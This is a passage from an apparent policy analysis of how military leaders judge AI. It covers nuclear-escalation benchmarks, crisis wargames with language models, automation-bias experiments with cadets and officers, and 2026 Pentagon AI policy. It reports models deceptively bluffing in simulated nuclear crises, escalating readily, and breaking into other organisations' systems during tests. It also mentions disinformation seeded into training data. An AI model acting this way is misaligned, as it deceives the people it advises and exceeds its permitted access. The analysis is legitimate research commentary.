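The written answers are more useful as a list of suspected gaps. Many respondents thought that the government lacked the expertise to check what companies told it and that it underestimated the pace of progress. One respondent thought that leaders overestimated what AI could do now or soon, but underestimated how hard it would be to fit language models into military equipment. These are opinions about colleagues, so they need checking too. The survey also closed before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late July that their models had broken into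 other organisations' systems during tests, and some respondents might have answered differently afterwards.

### What a good demonstration can hide

Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, and Philip Reiner, the head of IST, write in the survey's foreword that military algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest". For example, experts told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks was about 60 per cent overall but fell to about 30 per cent in snow. A demonstration on a clear day would not have revealed this drop. Newer public figures are hard to find.

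Language models also give false answers, which are hard to spot because they can read as well as true ones. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up. On short factual questions, the rate of false answers ranged from 27 to 85 per cent across the models tested. On questions about things that don't exist, the highest rate was 94 per cent. HalluLens dates from April 2025, so these figures describe older models. Its designers also chose difficult questions, and a staff officer asking about a well-known treaty would probably get fewer false answers.

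Michael Perry, an Air Force officer who now heads the Joint Staff's strategy development division, advises leaders to treat a language model as a junior lieutenant. In *Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), he proposes judging the model on character, competence and control, much as a commander judges a subordinate. The comparison encourages leaders to keep checking the model's work, but it can mislead them about its competence. A lieutenant who explains a plan clearly has usually understood it, and one who doesn't know the answer may hesitate, but a language model may give a wrong answer clearly and without hesitation.

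An enemy can also try to deceive the system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The number of English-language items in the archive from a pro-Kremlin network grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 in November 2025. The investigators also got one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 405B Base, to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. This shows that the model had memorised the article, but not that it would repeat the claims to an analyst who asked an ordinary question.

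False images are a more immediate problem. In July 2026 Google briefly offered a tool that let anyone create false satellite images, and within a day people had circulated fakes that appeared to show fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal. The audience at a demonstration won't find out how easy a system is to deceive unless the hosts invite someone to try.

### The same question, asked again

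An official who tries a model once sees only one of the answers it might give. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answers vary. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country made the decision and sometimes added a sentence about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, changing only the order of the options.

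In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. These are the results that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026:

| Model | Same answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
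| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

On average, the five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who sees one demonstration has an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and one who sees five still has a 33 per cent chance. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. Allowing less would probably make the answers more consistent, but it would not make them better. Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

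The country a model advised mattered more than the added sentences. Averaged over all eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when it advised the United States. The gap may reflect bias or real differences in strategy. Sentences that raised the danger and mentioned a nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on most of the others.

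Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found much larger effects from language. He gave nine models a game in which one country has nuclear weapons, its rival has none, and launching guarantees victory. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its own country was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese ones.

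In that easier scenario, Touchent also took a prompt that was already in English and added an instruction to do all the analysis in English. The launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. An officer could easily add such a sentence without expecting it to change the advice. But each result comes from only 30 runs, and the game was deliberately artificial. Consistency across languages also did not mean that a model was restrained, since five of the nine models launched at least two-thirds of the time in every language.

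### Language models in simulated crises

Seeing how a model behaves as a crisis develops takes more than a single question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action. Because the announcement and the action could differ, Payne could see when a model bluffed. Models did so without any instruction to deceive.

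No model gave way or withdrew, though some reduced the violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks happened, but rarely.

Deadlines changed which models won. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The sample is small, but the change in GPT-5.2's play is a good example of failure in unfamiliar conditions. An official who tried the model in an exercise without a deadline might think it too passive and then see it recommend nuclear strikes when time was running out.

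Earlier models behaved similarly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models tested escalated early in simulated conflicts. It also summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which had similar results for 12 newer models. Payne also cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

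The tasks in these experiments were very different from those in Jensen's, where every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. Payne's games went on for many turns and always produced a winner. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation and always offered the option of not escalating. A commander therefore cannot use any single figure from these studies to predict how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

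Studies of AI models often don't compare them with people. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same questions, so nobody knows whether the answers of five experts, or of one expert asked on five days, would agree more often than the models' did. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) more usefully gave models the same briefings and choices as people in training simulations. Even this comparison can't show whether an official would follow a model's advice.

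### From benchmark scores to a headquarters

The form of a test can change what a model appears to recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time in the escalation scenarios and 39 per cent elsewhere. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. The original questions had allowed only cooperation or refusal, so a headline saying that models reject arms control would have partly reflected the limited choice of answers.

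Developers also add instructions, documents and links to other software to the model a headquarters uses, and any of these may improve or worsen the results. GenAI.mil, for instance, checks Gemini's answers against stored Google search results to reduce false statements. BGR reports that some service members feared the search results would bring in bad information instead. Both effects are possible, and testing Gemini alone can't show which is larger.

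The best test would use the complete system, with its normal operators, poor data and an opponent trying to deceive it. Some IST respondents complained that the government can't run such a test independently. The Pentagon may hold classified results, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much better or worse a language model performs in a real command post than on a benchmark.

### Does anyone test what officials know?

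Direct tests of senior officials' knowledge of AI are very hard to find. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Pentagon had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, the people whose jobs involve building, buying or managing AI. In August 2024 the department planned to label these jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but warned that it needed more money. As of September 2025, the department had sent GAO no further information, and GAO still listed its recommendation for a timeline as open.

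Even a complete list of the people who work on AI would not show whether the generals they brief understand it. The IST survey asked about familiarity, which is not the same as understanding, and user counts show only that someone logged in. Researchers have run experiments on how knowledge affects reliance on AI, including one at West Point, but these don't show how much current leaders know.

A fairly simple test could show how well officials understand an AI system. An examiner could describe the system's task and conditions, ask officials how often it would succeed, and compare their estimates with measured results. Repeating this for clear weather, snow and deliberate attempts to deceive the system would show whether officials understood its limits or only remembered its average success rate. Officials might dislike the test, and the measured results might be secret, but the Pentagon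 could still test them privately.

Teaching officials about AI has more support than testing them on it. Annett and Giordano want officer education to cover what AI can and can't do, and when to doubt its recommendations. When asked what would help the military adopt AI, IST respondents most often named knowledge of AI among staff. But a course might make officers more confident without making them more accurate, which would be hard to detect without testing them before and after.

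### Judging AI by an old model

Officials can also be wrong about AI's limits because their knowledge, though once accurate, is out of date. One IST respondent complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Someone who saw a chatbot invent sources that year may have formed a fair opinion of that model and never tried a newer one.

Official channels add to the delay. Air University Press accepted Perry's guide in May 2025 and published it in March 2026, so its ratings of particular models were at least ten months old by the time leaders could read them. Perry had warned that the models were improving fast. The Pentagon announced in January 2026 that Grok would join GenAI.mil, and it arrived on 31 August, along with ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Until then, an official who used only GenAI.mil at work would have had trouble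 comparing Gemini with its rivals.

Critics of AI can make the same mistake. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry used the HalluLens figures to describe "frontier models", the most advanced ones, although the test was 16 months old. The models in the crisis simulations are not the newest either. Newer models may give fewer false answers or more consistent advice, but nobody can assume that they do without repeating the tests.

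Progress can also be uneven. A new language model may be much better at summarising reports while the vision software in a drone stays the same, so an official who revises a single opinion of "AI" as a whole may underrate the language model and overrate the vision software. As in the threshold model, refusing a good system can do as much harm as trusting a bad one. An official who rejected a system in 2025 should therefore ask for new results on the same task, under the same conditions that made it fail.

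## Experiments on knowledge, trust and reliance

People who know more about AI ought to be better at judging when to rely on it. Researchers have tested this by giving people an algorithm's advice and recording whether they followed it. Most participants were members of the public, cadets or officers rather than ministers, but their choices are better evidence of reliance than officials' statements about it.

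### Two errors and how to tell them apart

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias, or relying too much on a system, can lead people to favour its suggestions even when other information contradicts them. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. They make an error of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a missile launcher that the software missed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a reliable system's advice.

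To tell these errors apart, an experimenter has to know the right answer and what the person thought before receiving advice. In the usual design, a person decides whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, receives advice, and may then change the answer. Only rounds in which the advice contradicts the first answer are informative:

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the answer | Person changes it |
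|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Resists bad advice | Error of commission |
| Wrong | Right | Possible algorithm aversion | Uses good advice |

The aversion is only "possible" because the person may just be confident in what they saw. Experimenters can check this by sometimes saying that the advice comes from a human analyst. Someone who ignores the analyst as often as the algorithm probably doesn't dislike algorithms in particular. Testing for errors of omission requires a different experiment, in which the system sometimes gives no advice when it should.

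### A little knowledge

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this design with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails and practised on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and it seems to have been wrong about half the time. In the control rounds, participants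 got no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI. Familiarity, meaning how much the person had heard about AI from friends, the news and other sources, made up two-fifths of the score, and experience with programming and AI applications made up another two-fifths. Knowledge counted for only a fifth because the two quiz questions that measured it were so hard that 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right. The score therefore mostly reflects exposure to AI rather than understanding of it.

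Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change rose and then fell with each measure of background:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

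Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people with the least background are slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little rely on them too much, and those with the most strike a balance. Familiarity with AI changed people's reliance the most. This is worrying if officials learn about AI mainly from the news, because hearing about AI may make them more willing to follow it without making them better at judging it.

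The evidence on reliance among people with high combined scores is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above 0.86. The statistical model adds 1.289 times the score to the log-odds of a change and subtracts 1.547 times the score squared, so reliance peaks at a score of about 0.42. The estimate of 16 per cent appears to be for a perfect score, which nobody had. At 0.86, the formula gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. The formula also can't show reliance levelling off, because the squared term makes predicted reliance keep falling after the peak. The plain averages do level off, but few people had scores that high.

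It is also hard to say how often participants should have changed their answers. If the advice was wrong half the time in a choice between two answers, it was no better than guessing, and people who changed their answers less often were doing better. By that standard, people with the least background were better calibrated than those with a moderate amount. But participants could not know how bad the advice was, and at any moment half of them were reading that their adviser had been extensively tested.

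A better measure of calibration is whether people took the right advice. For participants who had done badly when practising, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes of answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. About half of these changes were improvements among those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that background in AI helped people tell good advice from bad, although people with more of it may also have been better at recognising aircraft.

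These effects are all small. Even with age, education, politics and task difficulty included, the statistical model explained very little of the variation in who changed their answers.

People's confidence in their own ability also mattered. When an algorithm advised them, people who got every practice picture wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every picture right. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from help.

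People who trusted AI more than average were substantially more likely to follow the algorithm when they read that it had been extensively tested, but this information made little difference to people with below-average trust. If officials respond similarly, a good test report will mostly persuade those already inclined to believe it, and a general who rejects a sound system may need other evidence.

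### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets made fewer errors of commission than the public, meaning that they switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice less often. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets did this 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated the probability of following it at 8.3 per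 cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for background in AI, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. The cadets made only 20 such errors in total, but the intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. This result is doubtful because the cadets' figure appears to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. If so, a cadet who recognised the aircraft, received the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would count as averse to algorithms. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, of which about 520 should have included AI advice, and the researchers analysed 516. Advice that is right half the time should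 contradict a person's first answer in only about half of those rounds, or 260.

The size of the figure supports the same conclusion. It covers 229 rounds, almost nine in ten of the rounds in which the advice was right, but cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so they can't have needed correcting nearly that often. They also changed their answers about as often for an algorithm (6.5 per cent of rounds) as for a human analyst (6.1 per cent), which suggests they had no special distrust of machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate cadets' distrust of the algorithm from confidence in their first answers.

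The finding about automation bias does not have this problem, because it is based only on people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one. If anything, it understates the difference, because cadets were probably right more often to begin with and so had more chances to make this mistake.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not make the cadets more accurate in this experiment because the researchers had made the advice right or wrong regardless of how the adviser was described.

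The cadets also distinguished between liking AI and trusting its accuracy. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think it had many beneficial uses. But among the public, the share who thought AI was more accurate than people exceeded the share who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

Training may be one reason the cadets did better. All West Point cadets learn the basics of AI and practise working with it, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". Kahn and colleagues think this training helped but say they can't prove it.

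Other explanations are possible. West Point selects its cadets, and those who answered the email may have been more conscientious than the rest. Before receiving any advice, the cadets were much better at the task than the public, who got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, little better than guessing. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries rather than one. A person's background in AI also did not significantly predict errors of commission once the model accounted for which group the person belonged to, which fits poorly with the training explanation. General military training, motivation or better eyesight could have protected the cadets instead.

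The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence. Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that the study suggested such training "could be effective" and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

### What changes an officer's trust

Students at the American war colleges may soon make decisions about AI programmes, many years before cadets do, because the armed services draw their generals and admirals from these officers. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. His *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

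He used a conjoint experiment, which tests many features at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of AI-enabled technologies that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. One might be a fully autonomous, ground-based system for strikes, and the next a partly autonomous drone for collecting intelligence. A computer randomly set nine features of each technology, including its precision, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. The other features varied randomly, so they should roughly cancel out, and the difference in average trust between fully and partly autonomous systems measures the effect of autonomy.

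Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full instead of partial autonomy | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
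| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths reduced trust by far the most, by about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Full autonomy was especially unpopular when the system carried out strikes, but officers trusted partly autonomous systems more than manually operated ones. They also cared more about having some regulation than about who imposed it, since average trust was almost the same under American (0.66) and international (0.67) regulation. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China and Russia had also adopted it.

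The officers' average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, which is above the middle of the scale. It fell below the middle, to 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians. Whether the officers are sceptical, as Lushenko describes them, therefore depends on what their trust is compared with.

The sample was small. In a January 2024 article for the Brookings Institution, Lushenko writes that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, and that these officers do not represent the US military as a whole. The number of ratings makes the averages more precise but not more representative.

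The design also mixes trust in the system with approval of the result. Before rating the system, officers learned how many civilians it had killed and how many soldiers it had saved. One officer wrote that they would distrust a system that killed 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers. Most people would object to that outcome even if the system had worked as its designers intended. A commander has to decide whether to trust a system before knowing the outcome, based on test results and experience.

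Lushenko applies his findings to strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war. But the officers read about Army units using a new technology in a war that had already begun, and he did not ask them about AI that advises a president. He argues that officers weigh similar factors at every level and suggests that researchers who disagree should test scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone runs such tests, the results are better evidence about weapons and battlefield systems than about strategic decisions.

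In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at civilian universities to become officers. He reports that the cadets trusted the technologies more than the older officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

This result seems to conflict with the one from West Point, where future officers were harder to mislead than civilians, but the two surveys measured different things. The West Point cadets could check advice against a picture, while Lushenko's cadets could only say how they felt about an imaginary system. Someone who readily accepts an inaccurate system in principle may still notice when it misidentifies an aircraft. But an officer who helps choose equipment has to judge it largely from descriptions, as Lushenko's cadets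 did.

### Approving a system without trusting it

Officers may also approve of a system they don't trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. One war-college officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future.

Lushenko points out that politicians and senior commanders may order officers to adopt AI, although war-college graduates have some say in how their service develops it and trains people to use it. The military also rewards people who follow their leaders' example, so an officer may accept a new system because respected colleagues use it.

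It can also be reasonable to approve of a system without trusting it to perform well, because approval depends on how the system compares with the alternatives. Under the threshold model, a machine that makes more mistakes than a person is sometimes still the better choice.

After a system is approved, officers who privately distrust it may override it so often that it brings no benefit, a risk that Lushenko mentions. They may also keep their doubts to themselves, and the people who ordered the system will then take its adoption as a sign that it works.

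### Soldiers and officers outside the United States

The two most realistic of these experiments took place in Israel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage, even though fears of automation bias are widespread.

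Some of this aversion may have been sound judgement. In the threshold model, a commander should demand a more accurate machine when wrong engagements do more harm. A soldier who accepts a recommendation to strike an isolated launcher but rejects an equally reliable one to strike an apartment block may be applying this rule. The rejection is a mistake only if the recommendation was reliable enough for the higher stakes.

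Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This is evidence that designers can change how much people rely on a system without changing its accuracy. But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Designers should therefore check that an explanation also helps people reject the system's recommendations when they are wrong.

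Research on officers elsewhere relies mostly on surveys. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen questioned 134 officers on the Finnish general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those invited. Most of these officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved in the decisions. Many said they could rely on an AI-generated picture of the battlefield if the system had been tested enough and they understood how it worked.

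The Finnish officers' views seem to have shifted. In autumn 2025, most answers to one question favoured using AI as widely as possible, and some officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage. But each year's course had different students, so the change may reflect who attended. The survey also can't show whether these officers would notice a mistake in the battlefield picture they said they could rely on.

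Lushenko mentions a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed much the same factors as the American officers he studied. This is some evidence that his results are not limited to the United States, although the two countries are close allies and their officers share much of their doctrine.

### From general opinions of AI to military AI

Many people have no experience of military AI and have to judge it by something more familiar. The survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests what they use. The researchers asked people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

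Support fell as the uses became more lethal and more automated. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular in every country, but its average rating was below the middle of the scale only in Britain (3.89 out of 7). People who objected to machines making life-and-death decisions were less likely to support that system, but this objection was almost unrelated to their overall support for the six uses.

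General optimism about AI was a much better predictor of support for its military use. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society, support was 0.45 points higher. A similar difference in willingness to use military force was associated with support only 0.17 points higher. The questions about benefits concerned economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity. None concerned how well AI performs military tasks such as recognising a tank, so people seem to apply their general opinion of AI to weapons.

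The connection may be weaker than it looks, because some people may simply give high ratings to most things. That would explain why people who perceived greater benefits, perceived greater risks or had more confidence in the international order all tended to support military AI more. The researchers suggest other reasons for the result on risk, including that people who see AI as powerful may consider it both promising and dangerous. Their survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

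Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, so people in the same country disagreed far more than the average Chinese respondent disagreed with the average German. Officials who assume that a rival's public thinks very differently about military AI are probably wrong, at least for the countries in this survey. But the survey measured what people found appropriate, not whether they would follow an algorithm's advice.

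### Does training calibrate trust?

Some evidence suggests that training helps people rely on AI when they should, but none of these studies assigned training at random. In the nine-country experiment, people with more background in AI made better use of the algorithm's advice. However, they had chosen to learn about AI or had jobs that required it, so they may have differed from other people in many ways. West Point cadets were better than civilians at resisting wrong advice, but their knowledge of AI did not clearly explain the difference. The Israeli experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they tested changes to the software, not the effect of training its users.

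Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a short course on AI could backfire. If people rely on AI most when they know a little about it, an hour's introduction might move a cautious officer from slight aversion to overconfidence. This is only a possibility, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

An armed service could test whether a course on AI helps officers judge its advice by choosing at random who takes the course first and giving all the officers the same task before and after that first course. The task should include right advice, wrong advice and missed alarms, to measure aversion and both forms of automation bias. Repeating the test a few months later with a different system would show whether officers had learned to judge AI in general or had only got used to one product.

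### How far the results reach

The aircraft experiments put participants under some time pressure by giving them only seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. But nobody was tired or in danger, and no lives depended on their answers. West Point cadets earned credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Real danger might make people check advice more carefully or cling to their first judgement, as stress may have done on the USS Vincennes. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

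Participants also had little chance to learn how good their adviser was. They received feedback during practice, before any advice appeared, and then saw at most ten recommendations. Soldiers who use a system every day can discover its weaknesses. Probasco saw soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switch off algorithms whose accuracy was falling. Daily users can also grow used to a system that is nearly always right and stop checking it, which a ten-round experiment would not reveal.

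Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The later result from West Point weakens that defence, because cadets made less than half as many errors of commission as civilians of the same age. The junior level of the task also makes the experiment less relevant to ministers and generals, who rarely see individual recommendations. They decide which system to buy, what level of confidence it must reach before it proposes a target, and how long people have to check.

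A leader's error at that level might not show up as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if senior people write standard procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault is theirs and not the operator's. They propose experiments on teams to study this.

Lushenko's officers are the closest of these groups to the people who make such decisions, but they rated their trust in systems rather than deciding how to use them. Researchers could study those decisions more directly by giving senior officers a test report on a system and asking them to set the confidence threshold and the time for review. A randomly chosen group would receive a report that included the system's accuracy in snow or its rate of false alarms. If those officers set stricter rules than the others, that would be evidence that a belief about accuracy had changed a decision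 to delegate.

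## From stated belief to policy, 2023 to 2026

Until researchers run such an experiment on senior officials, the best evidence of how leaders act on their beliefs about AI is the policies they issue. The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 allowed autonomous weapons but kept the senior reviews. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, President Biden asked for faster adoption and new safeguards. In 2026 the Trump administration issued a series of documents that put more weight on speed.

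### The January strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a six-page memo dated 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a "race" in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend. Hegseth didn't define the term or estimate either risk.

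He used "speed" to mean how quickly the department learns, updates its software and gets people to use it. This differs from machine speed, because a force could install a new model every month and still give its analysts an hour for each decision.

Whether delay is riskier than a badly aligned system depends on the task. If GenAI.mil misreads a request, someone has to rewrite a memo. The strategy's seven priority projects also include Agent Network, which develops AI agents (software that carries out a series of steps on its own) for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". An error there could kill people. In the threshold model, these two cases differ in the loss from a wrong decision, but Hegseth ranked the risks in the same order for both.

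He changed several rules to match. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't set by law. His list of possible obstacles includes testing and certification. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, not a law, so the board might be able to waive even the tests that the directive requires. There is no public sign that it has done so.

Hegseth also made fielding new models within 30 days of their release a "primary procurement criterion". Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to remove many of the old barriers, but they argue that the 30-day target could slow adoption instead of speeding it up, because operators will avoid models whose faults nobody has identified. The West Point experiment gives some support to this concern about algorithm aversion, since cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as well tested.

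The Pentagon's AI office has to measure how fast the projects deploy, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect missions. Hegseth didn't mention error rates, though a good measure of mission impact would have to include them. Future funding depends mainly on use and mission impact, and exercises that leave out AI may have their budgets reviewed. Rising use is poor evidence that officers believe in the systems, because an officer who adds AI to an exercise may only be protecting its budget.

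The priority projects were due to give their first demonstrations by 9 July, but Kane and Chaudhry say the department missed that deadline. Hegseth may still have been sincere, because a leader who believes that speed wins can run a department that moves slowly.

### The targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing on it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require" completely autonomous systems.

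The drafters also had doubts about AI. They wrote that relying on it exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines". They told the military to avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking".

The forecast and the warnings can conflict. Suppose software proposes 100 targets an hour and a staff can check only 20 properly. The commander can either strike fewer targets or check each one less carefully. The doctrine holds the commander responsible for the result, but it lacks the guidelines its drafters called for.

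The forecast appears in doctrine, which tells staffs how to plan. It didn't change which weapons need senior approval, because Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. It may matter more to officers who write requirements for new equipment, since they can now cite it when asking for a system that acts by itself. So far the Pentagon has announced something more modest. On 25 June it presented software that would give commanders options faster but, it said, would not select or strike targets autonomously.

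The Pentagon has not published the new doctrine, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Foreign governments therefore have to judge American intentions partly from leaks, and they are more likely to hear about the line on completely autonomous systems than about the appendix.

### The June memorandum and the overdue directive

President Trump made the belief about rivals official in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. He wrote that competitors were using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Robert Work had raised this only as a possibility in 2016. The public text gives no evidence for the claim, though Trump ordered a classified annex. He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI, including how other governments regulate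 it, which suggests that they didn't yet know enough.

Trump also blamed earlier administrations for slowing AI adoption with bureaucracy and for making the military depend on single companies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes both complaints about Biden's 2024 memorandum, which Trump's memorandum replaced.

The new memorandum required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. An annual review is a sensible way to keep officials from judging AI by an old model, provided that it includes new test results.

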